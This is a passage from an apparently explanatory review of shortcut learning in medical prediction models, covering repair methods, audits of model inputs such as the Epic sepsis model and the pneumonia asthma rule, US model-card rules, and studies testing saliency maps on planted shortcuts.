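A network might predict beer drinking from a knee X-ray by recognising the hospital. In related work on knee X-rays, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that patients and their outcomes differed significantly between clinical centres, so recognising the centre could help predict an outcome. Hill told Healthcare in Europe that a network could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. A network might also use real anatomy, since men and women may drink different amounts of beer and knee X-rays may show a patient's sex, as chest X-rays do.

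The experiment therefore can't identify the cue, and it doesn't show that any diagnostic network relies on one. But if a network can reach 0.73 on these data for a target with no medical connection to the image, a similar result for a plausible target, such as future knee pain, is weak evidence that the network has found signs of disease.

### Attempts to remove shortcuts

Some methods try to remove the cue from the features a network computes, so that later layers can't use it. Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, tried this with 80 breast cancer slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, 20 from each of four hospitals. Zhang left the foundation models unchanged and added a small adaptor that transforms their features. One classifier predicts the type of cancer from the transformed features, and another predicts the hospital. Training adjusts the adaptor to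 help the first classifier and hinder the second.

For the foundation model UNI, the AUROC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.95 to 0.58, while the AUROC for identifying the cancer type fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. The hospital classifier's accuracy dropped from 78% to 22%, roughly what guessing among four hospitals would give. The method worked less well on Phikon-v2, where the hospital AUROC fell only from 0.99 to 0.76.

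This result shows that an adaptor can hide most of the hospital signal with little loss in diagnostic performance, but not that the diagnosis had relied on that signal. Zhang tested on slides from the same four hospitals, where a classifier that used hospital markers would not have performed worse for it. The task was also easy, because Zhang kept only image patches that another foundation model had already classified with high confidence. The AUROC was 0.98 at the start, which left almost no room for improvement.

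The hospital classifier's failure also doesn't prove that the information is gone. The adaptor learned to defeat that particular classifier, and a new one trained on the adaptor's final output might recover part of the signal. Zhang reports no such test.

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared this adversarial approach with methods that divide the network's numbers into two parts. One part has to predict the disease and the other the suspected shortcut. Training minimizes

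total loss = classification loss + λ × dependence between the two parts

where λ sets how heavily the dependence counts. A high value pushes the network to keep information about the shortcut out of the disease part. The researchers tried several measures of dependence, including distance correlation, which is zero only if the parts are statistically independent. Another, maximum mean discrepancy, is a less obvious choice. It compares the overall distributions of the two parts, so two identical copies would count as perfectly separated even though each reveals everything about the other.

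The benchmark covered handwritten digits, chest X-rays in which the patient's sex was the shortcut, and eye scans with an artificial shortcut. The repairs improved classification when the training data contained a strong misleading correlation. Combining disentanglement with rebalancing, which shows the network extra copies of under-represented cases such as patients with the disease but without the shortcut, worked best. It took a similar amount of computation to rebalancing alone. Müller and Berens also found that the methods differed in how well they separated the shortcut from the information relevant to the task, and that these differences did not appear in the classification results. Two repaired networks can therefore have similar accuracy while one still contains much more information about the shortcut.

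Other repairs leave the cue in the network and change how the last layer uses it. Jabbour and colleagues trained a network to recognise pneumonia on unskewed data, froze every layer except the last, and retrained that layer to recognise heart failure on skewed data. When the data were skewed by age, the AUROC rose from 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.77) to 0.84 (0.73 to 0.92). The intervals are wide because the test set had only 111 patients. The method also requires unskewed data for a related disease.

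Prevalence calibration, the method of Kina and Petersen described earlier, corrects the scores themselves. For a patient with score *r*, in a group where the disease rate is *π*, the score at a common rate *π\** would be

adjusted score = *r*(*π\**/*π*) / [*r*(*π\**/*π*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *π\**)/(1 − *π*)]

Suppose 75% of patients with drains and 25% of those without have a pneumothorax, and the scores are adjusted to a common rate of 50% in both groups. A score of 0.60 for a patient with a drain becomes 0.33, while a score of 0.50 for a patient without one becomes 0.75, so the patient without a drain now ranks higher.

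Kina and Petersen scored the network by the harmonic mean of its AUROC on images that followed the drain pattern and its AUROC on images that broke it. On CheXpert, recalibration raised this score from 0.37 to 0.73, while retraining only the last layer on balanced data reached 0.56. But a hospital that tested the repaired network on data like its training data would mainly see the drop in AUROC on images that followed the pattern, and would think the network had become much worse.

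### Whether repairs work at new hospitals

These experiments changed the correlation between the shortcut and the disease, or tried to hide the shortcut, but did not test the repaired network at a new hospital. A network that no longer uses drains could still fail there because it relies on another cue that nobody thought to remove.

In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025), Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh trained a "teacher" network on a small, carefully selected set of images without the shortcut. They then trained a "student" network on a large set with the shortcut, while also pushing its predictions at several layers to agree with the teacher's. In many cases the student performed about as well as a network trained without the shortcut, even on data that differed from the training set. This is encouraging, but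 the researchers had added the shortcuts themselves, so they knew which images were free of them.

The closest evidence for a shortcut between real hospitals comes from Zech and colleagues. Their network trained on balanced data kept its accuracy in Indiana, but it had never used the shortcut.

Tests on outside data are also uncommon in related work. The review by Phuntsho and colleagues includes 322 published studies that made controlled comparisons, but only 97 of them tested a relevant version on independent outside data.

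### Planted and natural shortcuts

Planted shortcuts are simpler than the ones that arise in hospitals. In Jabbour and colleagues' training data, a single known attribute matched the diagnosis perfectly. At Mount Sinai, 15 of the 19 patient and process variables were associated with fractures, and the other four were associated with them on at least one scanner. Removing one cue therefore leaves many others for a network to use. Some natural cues also can't be cut out of the image. *Mask of Truth* found shortcuts by covering parts of chest X-rays, but the same test on glaucoma images found none. According to the paper, a network may still use the wrong feature within the correct region.

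Even experiments with a natural cue may make it more clear-cut than it is in practice. Kina and Petersen had drain labels for only part of CheXpert, so they trained a classifier to label the rest. They then kept only the images that scored in roughly the highest and lowest tenths and discarded the uncertain ones. A hospital would have to apply the correction to the uncertain cases as well.

For these reasons, the size of a planted effect is a poor guide to how much a deployed network relies on shortcuts, and repairs will probably do worse in practice than in these tests. The objection is weaker against the claim that networks use shortcuts at all, because the hip, pneumothorax and melanoma networks had learned from ordinary clinical images. In the melanoma study, the researchers added ink only for the test. A shortcut also doesn't have to correlate perfectly with the diagnosis for a network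 to use it. Müller and Berens found that reliance on a shortcut varied with its strength in the training data, as Zech and colleagues had found when they moved pneumonia cases between hospitals.

The objection is most serious for methods that correct for a shortcut, because most of them require someone to identify it first. At Mount Sinai, age and sex would have been the obvious variables to balance, but matching on them left the AUROC at 0.76.

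## Audits that read the list of inputs

People can check a model built on hospital records for shortcuts by reading its named inputs before a hospital uses it. This kind of review exposed the fault in the 1990s pneumonia models that rated patients with asthma as low-risk.

### How the asthma rule came to light

In the mid-1990s, a project across several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

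The project also trained a less accurate system that expressed what it learned as short rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The researchers asked the project's doctors about this rule at their next meeting, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern in the data was probably real and that it reflected the intensive care these patients usually received.

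Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A patient who came in early may really have a milder infection, whereas the benefit of intensive care disappears if the hospital sends the patient home. Both explanations are interpretations of the pattern, not measurements, but the intensive-care explanation was enough to make the rule dangerous for deciding whom to admit.

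Nobody could read the neural networks in the same way. Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the networks had "certainly" learned the asthma pattern too, but Caruana wrote "probably" in his 2017 slides. The researchers could have checked by changing the asthma entry from yes to no for the same patients and comparing the predictions. But that check only finds patterns somebody already suspects, and the researchers rejected the networks because they might also have learned patterns nobody had thought of. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive more aggressive treatment, and a network could then learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home.

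Testing on held-out patients would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care. The project chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a newer kind of readable model, which predicts the log-odds of death as a sum:

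log-odds of death = baseline + a curve for each input + a surface for each selected pair of inputs

The model had 56 terms, one for each of 46 inputs and 10 pairs of inputs, and a person could view each one as a graph. If the asthma term were −0.5, for example, it would multiply the odds of death by e^−0.5, or about 0.61. This would lower a patient's risk from the average of 10.9% to 6.9%.

Being readable did not make the model less accurate. On 4,352 held-out patients it had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so they were roughly as accurate as the readable model. A hospital choosing between them by AUROC alone would have had no reason to prefer the readable model, even though it could see that model's fault.

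The graphs showed the asthma effect again and two similar effects that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but they recommend investigating before anyone edits the model.

An expert can repair such a model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing its graph. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not change the average predicted risk. Redrawing the graph is harder, because how much asthma would raise the risk without intensive care cannot be estimated from data on patients who received it. Retraining without asthma as an input could also fail, since the model might learn part of the same effect from wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are also inputs.

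*Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes the original model as correct for actuarial use, such as by a health insurer, but in need of repair before it guides treatment. An audit therefore has to begin by establishing what the hospital wants to use the model for.

Reading every term also becomes impractical as models grow. Caruana and colleagues' second model, for hospital readmission, had 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms. That was too many to go through graph by graph in the paper, so they showed the six terms that raised the predicted risk most for each of three patients. Someone reading only those terms could easily miss a fault that affects few patients or lowers the predicted risk.

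### Who could see the inputs of ESM v1

The first Epic sepsis model was small enough to read in full. Emily Barey of Epic told Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning* that the model had 50 variables. It was a logistic regression, the kind of model the pneumonia project had chosen because people could inspect its weights.

Information about those variables had been public since February 2019, when Bennett and colleagues listed medications and procedures among the inputs in their Colorado evaluation. In 2021, Barey specifically named medication orders. In June 2021, after Michigan published its first evaluation, Epic said that administrators had access to the full formula and the inputs, according to MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find*.

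A reader of the Colorado paper could suspect that antibiotics were among the medications, but could not tell how much they affected the score. An administrator with the formula could look up the weight on an antibiotic order and calculate how much the order raised a patient's score. Epic's statement does not show how long administrators had had this access or how many used it.

The formula also omits the definition of the label, which an auditor needs. Andrew Wong, the first author of Michigan's 2021 study, described the definition to MedCity News and said that its billing codes had in effect trained the model to identify which patients a hospital would bill for sepsis. An antibiotic order is a much more worrying input once an auditor knows that the model's target is itself a clinician's action. Both the use of antibiotic orders as an input and the definition of the label were public by the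 summer of 2021.

It is unclear why this information did not lead hospitals to object to the inputs, but one likely reason is that an antibiotic order looks like a sensible input. The asthma rule attracted attention because it contradicted what doctors knew. Doctors would expect a positive weight on antibiotics in a sepsis model, since patients who receive antibiotics are more likely to have sepsis, so somebody scanning the formula for odd weights would pass over it. To find the problem, an auditor has to ask whether the order would exist when the warning is supposed to help.

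Barey said that Epic had studied hundreds of variables to see which best predicted sepsis. She presented the resulting model as an improvement on SIRS, a simple count of signs of inflammation. By Epic's own analysis, its model identified about 10% more septic patients in time and raised alerts for 27% fewer patients. Orders that reflect a doctor's suspicion could improve a model's results in such a comparison without giving the doctor any new information.

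Bennett and colleagues had the list of inputs in 2019. Because scores rose so late, they warned that the hospitals' existing sepsis programme might already have noticed some of the patients. They suggested that where the model ran might explain some of the delay, but they did not connect the delay to the medication inputs.

Most of the criticism in 2021 concerned accuracy, billing codes and the number of alerts. Anand Habib, a physician who wrote a commentary on the Michigan study, described a patient with lung disease who set off sepsis warnings two or three times a day because he was short of breath and had a fast heart rate. If Habib was right about the cause, removing every order from the model would not have stopped those warnings. An audit for process features can miss serious faults of other kinds.

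Wong advised hospitals to validate the model on their own patients. This is good advice, but the result depends on which scores the hospital counts. Michigan's later study showed that including scores calculated after clinicians had acted would have made the model look accurate.

An audit in 2019 could have given a hospital a reason to run the test that Kamran and colleagues reported five years later, though it could not have predicted their result of 0.47. The test needs only the model's saved scores and the times of clinicians' orders. Colorado was poorly suited to it because patients there received their first scores so late. MetroHealth, which ran the model silently in its emergency department in 2019, was better suited. So the main obstacle for Epic's customers was probably knowing what to ask about the inputs, rather than getting access to them. Outside researchers lacked the formula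 and, until 2021, a clear account of the label.

### Three questions for each input

Yang and colleagues propose a way of asking. The hospital first states which patients the model is for, at what stage of care, which outcome it predicts, how far ahead and how often. It then traces where each important input comes from. Their advice on inputs comes down to three questions:

- Who or what generates this input: a routine schedule, a care protocol, or somebody's suspicion?
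- Would it exist before anyone suspected the disease?
- Does it mean the same at the next hospital?

For a model meant to warn of sepsis before doctors suspect it, three common inputs get quite different answers:

| | Antibiotic order | Lactate value | Heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what generates it? | A doctor who suspects an infection or wants to prevent one | The patient's blood, but only after somebody orders the test | A monitor, or a nurse on a routine round |
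| Would it exist before suspicion? | Rarely | Only where the hospital tests routinely | Usually |
| Does it mean the same elsewhere? | Only if prescribing habits match | The number does, but who has one depends on testing habits | Usually, if both hospitals record it the same way |
| What to do | Remove it | Compare the model with and without it, before suspicion | Keep it, but check how the record stores it |

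The antibiotic order is the easiest input to judge. Yang and colleagues class antibiotics among the treatments that already reflect a clinical decision. Before doctors suspect an infection, almost every patient's entry is "no order", so the input can do little to rank patients and may be falsely reassuring. The same input could be useful in a model that ranks patients whom doctors are already treating, so the audit starts with the model's stated purpose.

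Whether an order means the same at another hospital depends on two things, and Yang and colleagues' appendix gives a formula that separates them. It assumes that, given the model's other inputs, illness affects ordering only through the doctor's suspicion. In words:

difference in order rates between sick and other patients = (order rate when suspected − order rate when not suspected) × (share of sick patients suspected − share of other patients suspected)

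At the invented hospital C, doctors suspect sepsis in 90% of septic patients and 15% of the others, and they order a lactate test for exactly those they suspect. The difference in order rates between septic patients and the others is 1 × 0.75 = 0.75. The AUROC of a yes-or-no input is 0.5 plus half this difference, or 0.875, as calculated earlier. Hospital D tests everyone, so the first factor is zero and the AUROC is 0.5.

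A hospital can fall between these extremes even if its doctors are just as perceptive. If they suspect the same patients as the doctors at hospital C but order the test for only half of them, the difference is 0.375 and the AUROC is 0.69. An auditor can therefore learn a good deal about whether a test order will still be predictive at a new hospital by asking whom the hospital tests and why, before running the model there.

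The pneumonia model shows why the auditor should ask about a change of use as well as a change of hospital. Asthma is in the patient's history long before anyone suspects pneumonia, and it fails as a predictor only because the model's users planned to change the care that explained its link with survival. To find this problem, someone had to see that the model counted asthma as protective, which a list of inputs would not show.

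Yang and colleagues also scrutinise the label in this way. They accept that a model may legitimately predict an outcome such as the time of the first antibiotic, but not that doing so shows the model recognises a change in the patient before the doctor does.

### Why deleting orders is not enough

The lactate value is harder to judge than the antibiotic order because the number describes the patient's body, while its presence in the record shows that someone chose to measure it. Deleting the lactate order from the inputs leaves both kinds of information in place.

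In the pneumonia data, for example, the 46 inputs included no test or drug orders, yet the readable model still learned from whether doctors had ordered a blood urea nitrogen test, which can reveal kidney damage. The dataset recorded a zero when staff had not measured the value or had assumed it was normal. Most patients had a zero, and the model lowered their predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors typically did not order the test for patients who looked healthy, so the zero reflected the doctor's impression even though the column appeared to hold a laboratory value.

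Filling the gaps with an average may not solve this, because a model made of decision trees can pick out the patients whose value is exactly the average and so recover who went untested. Removing the measurement from the inputs works, but it also discards what the measurement showed about the body. A developer could instead use only measurements that staff take from nearly everyone, as Prasad and colleagues did with their triage model, and accept a lower AUROC among patients who have had tests.

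Even heart rate can fail an audit, as it did in the pneumonia data, where it mostly recorded whether somebody had considered the patient's pulse abnormal. The value was zero for 91% of patients, again meaning that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. Caruana and colleagues noticed that the graph for heart rate had an odd shape, checked the data, and found no recorded rate between 40 and 120. If a hospital that stores every reading had adopted the model, a healthy patient with a pulse of 80 would have fallen in a range where the model had no training data.

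An auditor who reads only the list of inputs will miss this, because it can't be inferred from the name "heart rate". The audit should also include the range of each input, the share of patients for whom it is missing, and how the record represents a missing value. It should check timing as carefully. Yang and colleagues distinguish between when staff collect a sample, when the laboratory produces a result, and when the result becomes visible, which can be hours apart. They recommend running the model silently on the new hospital's live data to see how late the inputs arrive and how often they are missing.

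Because suspicion also prompts ordinary measurements, no list of inputs to delete can remove every trace of it. The audit therefore has to lead to a test of the model's performance before a recognition proxy, such as the first relevant order. The appendix shows how an ordinary evaluation can hide the problem by splitting an alert's apparent warning time into two parts:

time from alert to recorded event = time from alert to recognition proxy + time from recognition proxy to recorded event

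In the earlier example, with a lactate order at 14:00, an alert at 14:15 and sepsis at 18:00, the apparent warning of 3 hours 45 minutes is the 4 hours from the order to sepsis minus the 15 minutes from the order to the alert. Yang and colleagues construct a case in which a model has an AUROC of 1.0 and warns long before every recorded event, but always after the clinician has recognised the problem.

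The result of this test depends on the proxy used for the moment of suspicion. A note mentioning a possible infection may be close to that moment, but doctors write such notes inconsistently and sometimes late. A blood culture order has a clear time but may be part of routine screening. Treatment usually comes later, after much of the chance for an early warning has passed. Yang and colleagues advise choosing the proxy in advance and repeating the analysis with plausible alternatives.

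Their proposed framework rests on mathematical arguments, and they analysed no patient data. Nobody has yet shown that two auditors using it would judge an input the same way, or how often it would catch a model that later fails. The inputs of ESM v1 are an easy example in hindsight because Kamran and colleagues had already shown where to look.

### What guidelines and US rules ask about inputs

Researchers who follow TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for prediction models that Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024, define each predictor and state how and when they measured it. Reviewers can use a companion tool, PROBAST+AI, to judge a study's risk of bias. One question in the original PROBAST is whether every predictor will be available when the model is meant to be used.

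Those questions can identify discharge codes and other information from the future. They may miss an antibiotic order, because it is already in the record when the model runs and authors can define it precisely. Yang and colleagues describe their questions as a complement to TRIPOD+AI, and call the dependence on clinicians' judgment a blind spot of current evaluation practice. A reviewer could still raise this problem under PROBAST by reading "when the model is meant to be used" as "before anyone suspects sepsis", but only if the developers state that purpose. Neither TRIPOD+AI nor PROBAST requires a company to publish anything about a model it sells.

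Since January 2025, US rules have required certified health record software that offers a predictive tool to give users 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include the tool's developer and funding, its intended use, known risks and training data, how the developer validated it, and how well it performs.

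The attributes give less detail about individual inputs. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists whether the tool uses specific demographic data, social determinants of health, or data on health status and assessments. Such attributes could reveal that a model uses a patient's race but would not by themselves reveal that it uses antibiotic orders, although the descriptions of intended use and training data might lead a careful reader to ask about them.

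The requirement still applies in early December 2026 but ends on December 28, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. On October 26, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) released a rule called HTI-5, which removes the source attributes for predictive tools and the developers' duty to apply risk management to those tools, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

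Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC originally proposed to remove 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility for the model cards. The final rule removes only 14 criteria, but it still eliminates the model cards. Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC gave three reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

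A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that the cards' real readers are the hospital teams that buy and oversee such tools, not clinicians in the middle of a shift. This answers the point about clinicians well, because auditing inputs is a committee's job before deployment. Nonalgorithmic also notes that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

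The history of ESM v1 partly supports both sides. Epic said that administrators could see the whole formula, which is more than a model card contains, but this did not prevent the problem. Still, even a committee that knows what to ask needs the information before it can begin. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to require them again with every update. To audit a sepsis model, a hospital would also need the full list of inputs, the source of each one, how the model treats missing values, and how the developer defined and dated the label.

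## Tests of audits for image models

An X-ray network takes only an image as input, so an auditor has to infer which patterns in the image the network uses. The most common tool is a saliency map, an estimate of which parts of the image influenced the output. Several teams have tested saliency maps and other audits on networks in which they had planted a shortcut, so they knew what the audits should find.

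### How to compute a saliency map

The simplest kind takes three steps:

1. Run the X-ray through the network and record the score for one finding, such as pneumonia.
2. For every pixel, calculate how fast that score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter.
3. Colour each pixel by the size of the result and lay the colours over the X-ray.

In symbols:

saliency of a pixel = | ∂(score) / ∂(pixel brightness) |

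Suppose a network's score is 4 times the brightness of a corner marker minus 2 times the brightness of the lung. The map colours the marker twice as strongly as the lung, but it doesn't show that a brighter lung lowers the score, which would be alarming in a pneumonia detector. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* lists as a limitation of the method that the map does not distinguish pixels that support a diagnosis from pixels that count against it. The derivative also describes only tiny changes. If the marker has already pushed the score to its ceiling, brightening it slightly changes nothing, so the map can leave the marker blank even though it decided the result.

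Later methods try to fix such problems. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many slightly noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds up the derivatives as the image fades in from a blank. Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals to get a sharper map. Grad-CAM keeps the squares that raise the score in the coarse grid of the network's last image-processing layer, then enlarges the result to fit the X-ray. LIME and SHAP hide patches of the image in many combinations and use the resulting scores to estimate how much each patch contributed.

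All of these methods show which part of the image the network relied on, but they do not identify the feature it used there. A bright patch over the lower lung could mean that the network detected fluid or that it detected the contrast typical of one hospital's scanner.

Saliency maps also show little when a cue is spread across the whole image. If a network used only the average brightness of a 224 by 224 pixel X-ray, its output would have the same derivative with respect to all 50,176 pixels, and the map would be one even colour. This matters for hospital markers because Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify an X-ray's hospital from most regions of the image.

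### Shortcuts the auditor does not suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether an engineer could use such explanations to find a shortcut without already knowing about it. They trained networks on hand X-rays (to estimate bone age), knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In each task, they added a cue (a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To check that the networks had learned the cue, they added it to images from other classes. This moved more than 85% of those images into the cue's class in networks that counted as defective, and fewer than 10% in sound networks.

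The researchers compared maps using a similarity index on which identical pictures score 1 and random ones score well below 0.1. For the hospital tag on hand X-rays, the results were:

| Maps compared | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective network on tagged images, against an ideal map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
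| Sound network on tagged images, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Defective network against sound network, on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps mark the tag when the network uses it (top row), but they also mark it, only somewhat less, when the network ignores it (middle row). An auditor who saw the tag marked could therefore easily raise a false alarm. No method reliably showed that the network depended on the blurred background.

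The bottom row represents an auditor who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this auditor, but their figures support that only loosely. By their rule of thumb, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, so three of the four methods did produce different maps for the two networks. However, separately trained networks may produce different maps anyway, and a real auditor has no sound network for comparison.

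The team tested two other kinds of explanation. In concept activation, the auditor supplies examples of a concept, such as the tag, and the method measures how much a class score depends on that concept. It detected the tag and the stripes with few false alarms but missed the blur, even when the researchers tested for it specifically. The second method ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. It helped only if the auditor already knew the cue and started from an image that contained it.

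Finally, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one group that the classifier might rely on a misleading cue. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
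|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who had both a warning and concept activation rejected the defective model. The explanations created some doubt among people without a warning, whose median rating fell from 4 to 3, but a 3 is closer to neutral than to rejection.

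Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to how Adebayo and colleagues had measured success. They constructed ideal explanation maps and maps of pure noise for pictures of simple shapes. The earlier study's measure for known cues gave the ideal maps 1.000 and the noise 0.965, so it barely distinguished the two.

Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human auditor with a second classifier that predicted, from an explanation alone, whether a network used a shortcut. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks that used it and 100 that did not, and tested the classifier on networks left out of its training. The classifier was right 80% of the time from saliency maps when the cue was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise across the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 84% to 90% of the time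 on images that lacked the cue but belonged to the class the cue had accompanied.

The maps therefore contain information about shortcuts that people often can't see. Hospitals would find this hard to use, though, because the classifier had learned from dozens of networks with that same cue planted in them, so someone had to think of the cue first.

### Maps of planted cues in chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They trained networks to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on chest X-rays from CheXpert. They added one of three cues to between 0% and 100% of the positive images: a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted edge that hid part of the picture. Networks trained with the cue in every positive image had an AUROC of almost 1 on test images with the same pattern, so an accuracy test would have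 ranked the worst networks highest.

The researchers scored each method by the share of the cue's pixels that were among the 10% of image pixels the method marked most strongly. A random map would score about 0.10. SHAP did best of the five methods that work on an existing network. It was very good at finding tags but poor at finding lines, probably because a small tag fits inside one of the patches that SHAP hides and a long line does not. Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network relied on the cue, which is consistent with the false alarms in the earlier study.

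Attri-Net, which is a network rather than a method for explaining one, gave the best balance. It draws a map for each disease and makes its diagnosis from those maps alone, using logistic regression. It can also produce one summary picture per disease. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes a version trained on X-rays in which the positive cardiomegaly images had a tag reading "CXR-ROOM1". The text was legible in the summary picture for cardiomegaly and faintly visible in the one for edema (fluid in the lungs).

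Someone who suspected nothing could have read that tag, so this is one of the better results for finding an unknown cue. But a cue that changed position between images might be too blurred to see in such a summary, and a hospital can't apply the method to a product with a different design.

The findings of Sun and colleagues are compatible with those of Adebayo and colleagues. Sun and colleagues measured whether a map points to a strong, known cue. They counted only images in which the cue changed the diagnosis, and their score requires knowing where the cue is. They did not test whether a person would notice an unknown cue, and they name tests with people as the next step.

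### Heatmaps shown to clinicians

Regulators have hoped that clinicians could use explanations to catch a model's mistakes. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant reviewed short descriptions and chest X-rays of real patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

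Clinicians first diagnosed two patients without help and then six with model predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The team had trained a network to predict age and presented its output as a pneumonia score. Its heatmaps highlighted bones, whose density falls with age, rather than the lungs.

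Without any model, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The published changes from that baseline imply these accuracies:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. The difference, 2.3 points when calculated from unrounded figures, was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may still have had a moderate benefit, but even 7.2 points would not have offset the loss of accuracy.

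Heatmaps are more likely to reveal a model's bias in an audit before deployment than they were in this experiment. Each clinician saw only three biased predictions and was trying to diagnose a patient rather than judge a model. An auditor who looked at 200 heatmaps in a row and saw collarbones highlighted in most of them might well ask why. The study is stronger evidence against relying on heatmaps as a safeguard at the bedside than against using them in audits.

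Another study found little benefit from heatmaps even when nobody had biased the model. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes how 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. The additional gain from the heatmaps was not statistically significant.

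### Real shortcuts that saliency maps helped to expose

Defenders of saliency maps can point to successes outside the laboratory. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) cites the COVID-19 networks that DeGrave and colleagues examined, where interpretability methods revealed that the networks relied on something other than the disease. CLP Magazine reports that the team used explainable methods partly because most AI is opaque.

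The maps succeeded in leading the researchers to the left-right markers, which no accuracy figure could have done. But the researchers already had good reason to suspect their data, and they confirmed what the maps suggested by swapping the markers between X-rays.

Adebayo and colleagues similarly recommend that an auditor who suspects a visible cue compute maps on images that contain it, for the diagnosis it is supposed to favour. The published successes can't show how often this works, because a team whose maps reveal nothing has little to publish.

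### Audits that test behaviour

Other audits change something, or measure something inside the network, and compare the results across many images. They differ in what an auditor must know and have:

| Audit | Must the auditor name a suspect? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the hospital from internal features | Yes | Images labelled by hospital and access to the network's internal numbers |
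| Shortcut test | Yes | Labelled training images and the means to retrain the network many times |
| Image edits | Yes | An image generator that can add or remove the cue; the auditor only has to run the network |
| Comparison of map regions (OSCAR) | Yes, but not what it looks like | Labelled images, access to the network's internals and two extra networks |

A hospital that buys a finished product can usually do little more than run it on its own images, so image edits would be the only practical audit of the four.

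### Predicting the hospital from internal features

The auditor trains a simple classifier to predict the hospital from the features the network computes, as Badgeley and colleagues did for the scanner model. The same procedure works for a patient's age or sex. Its main weakness is false alarms, because the features can encode information that the network doesn't use in its predictions.

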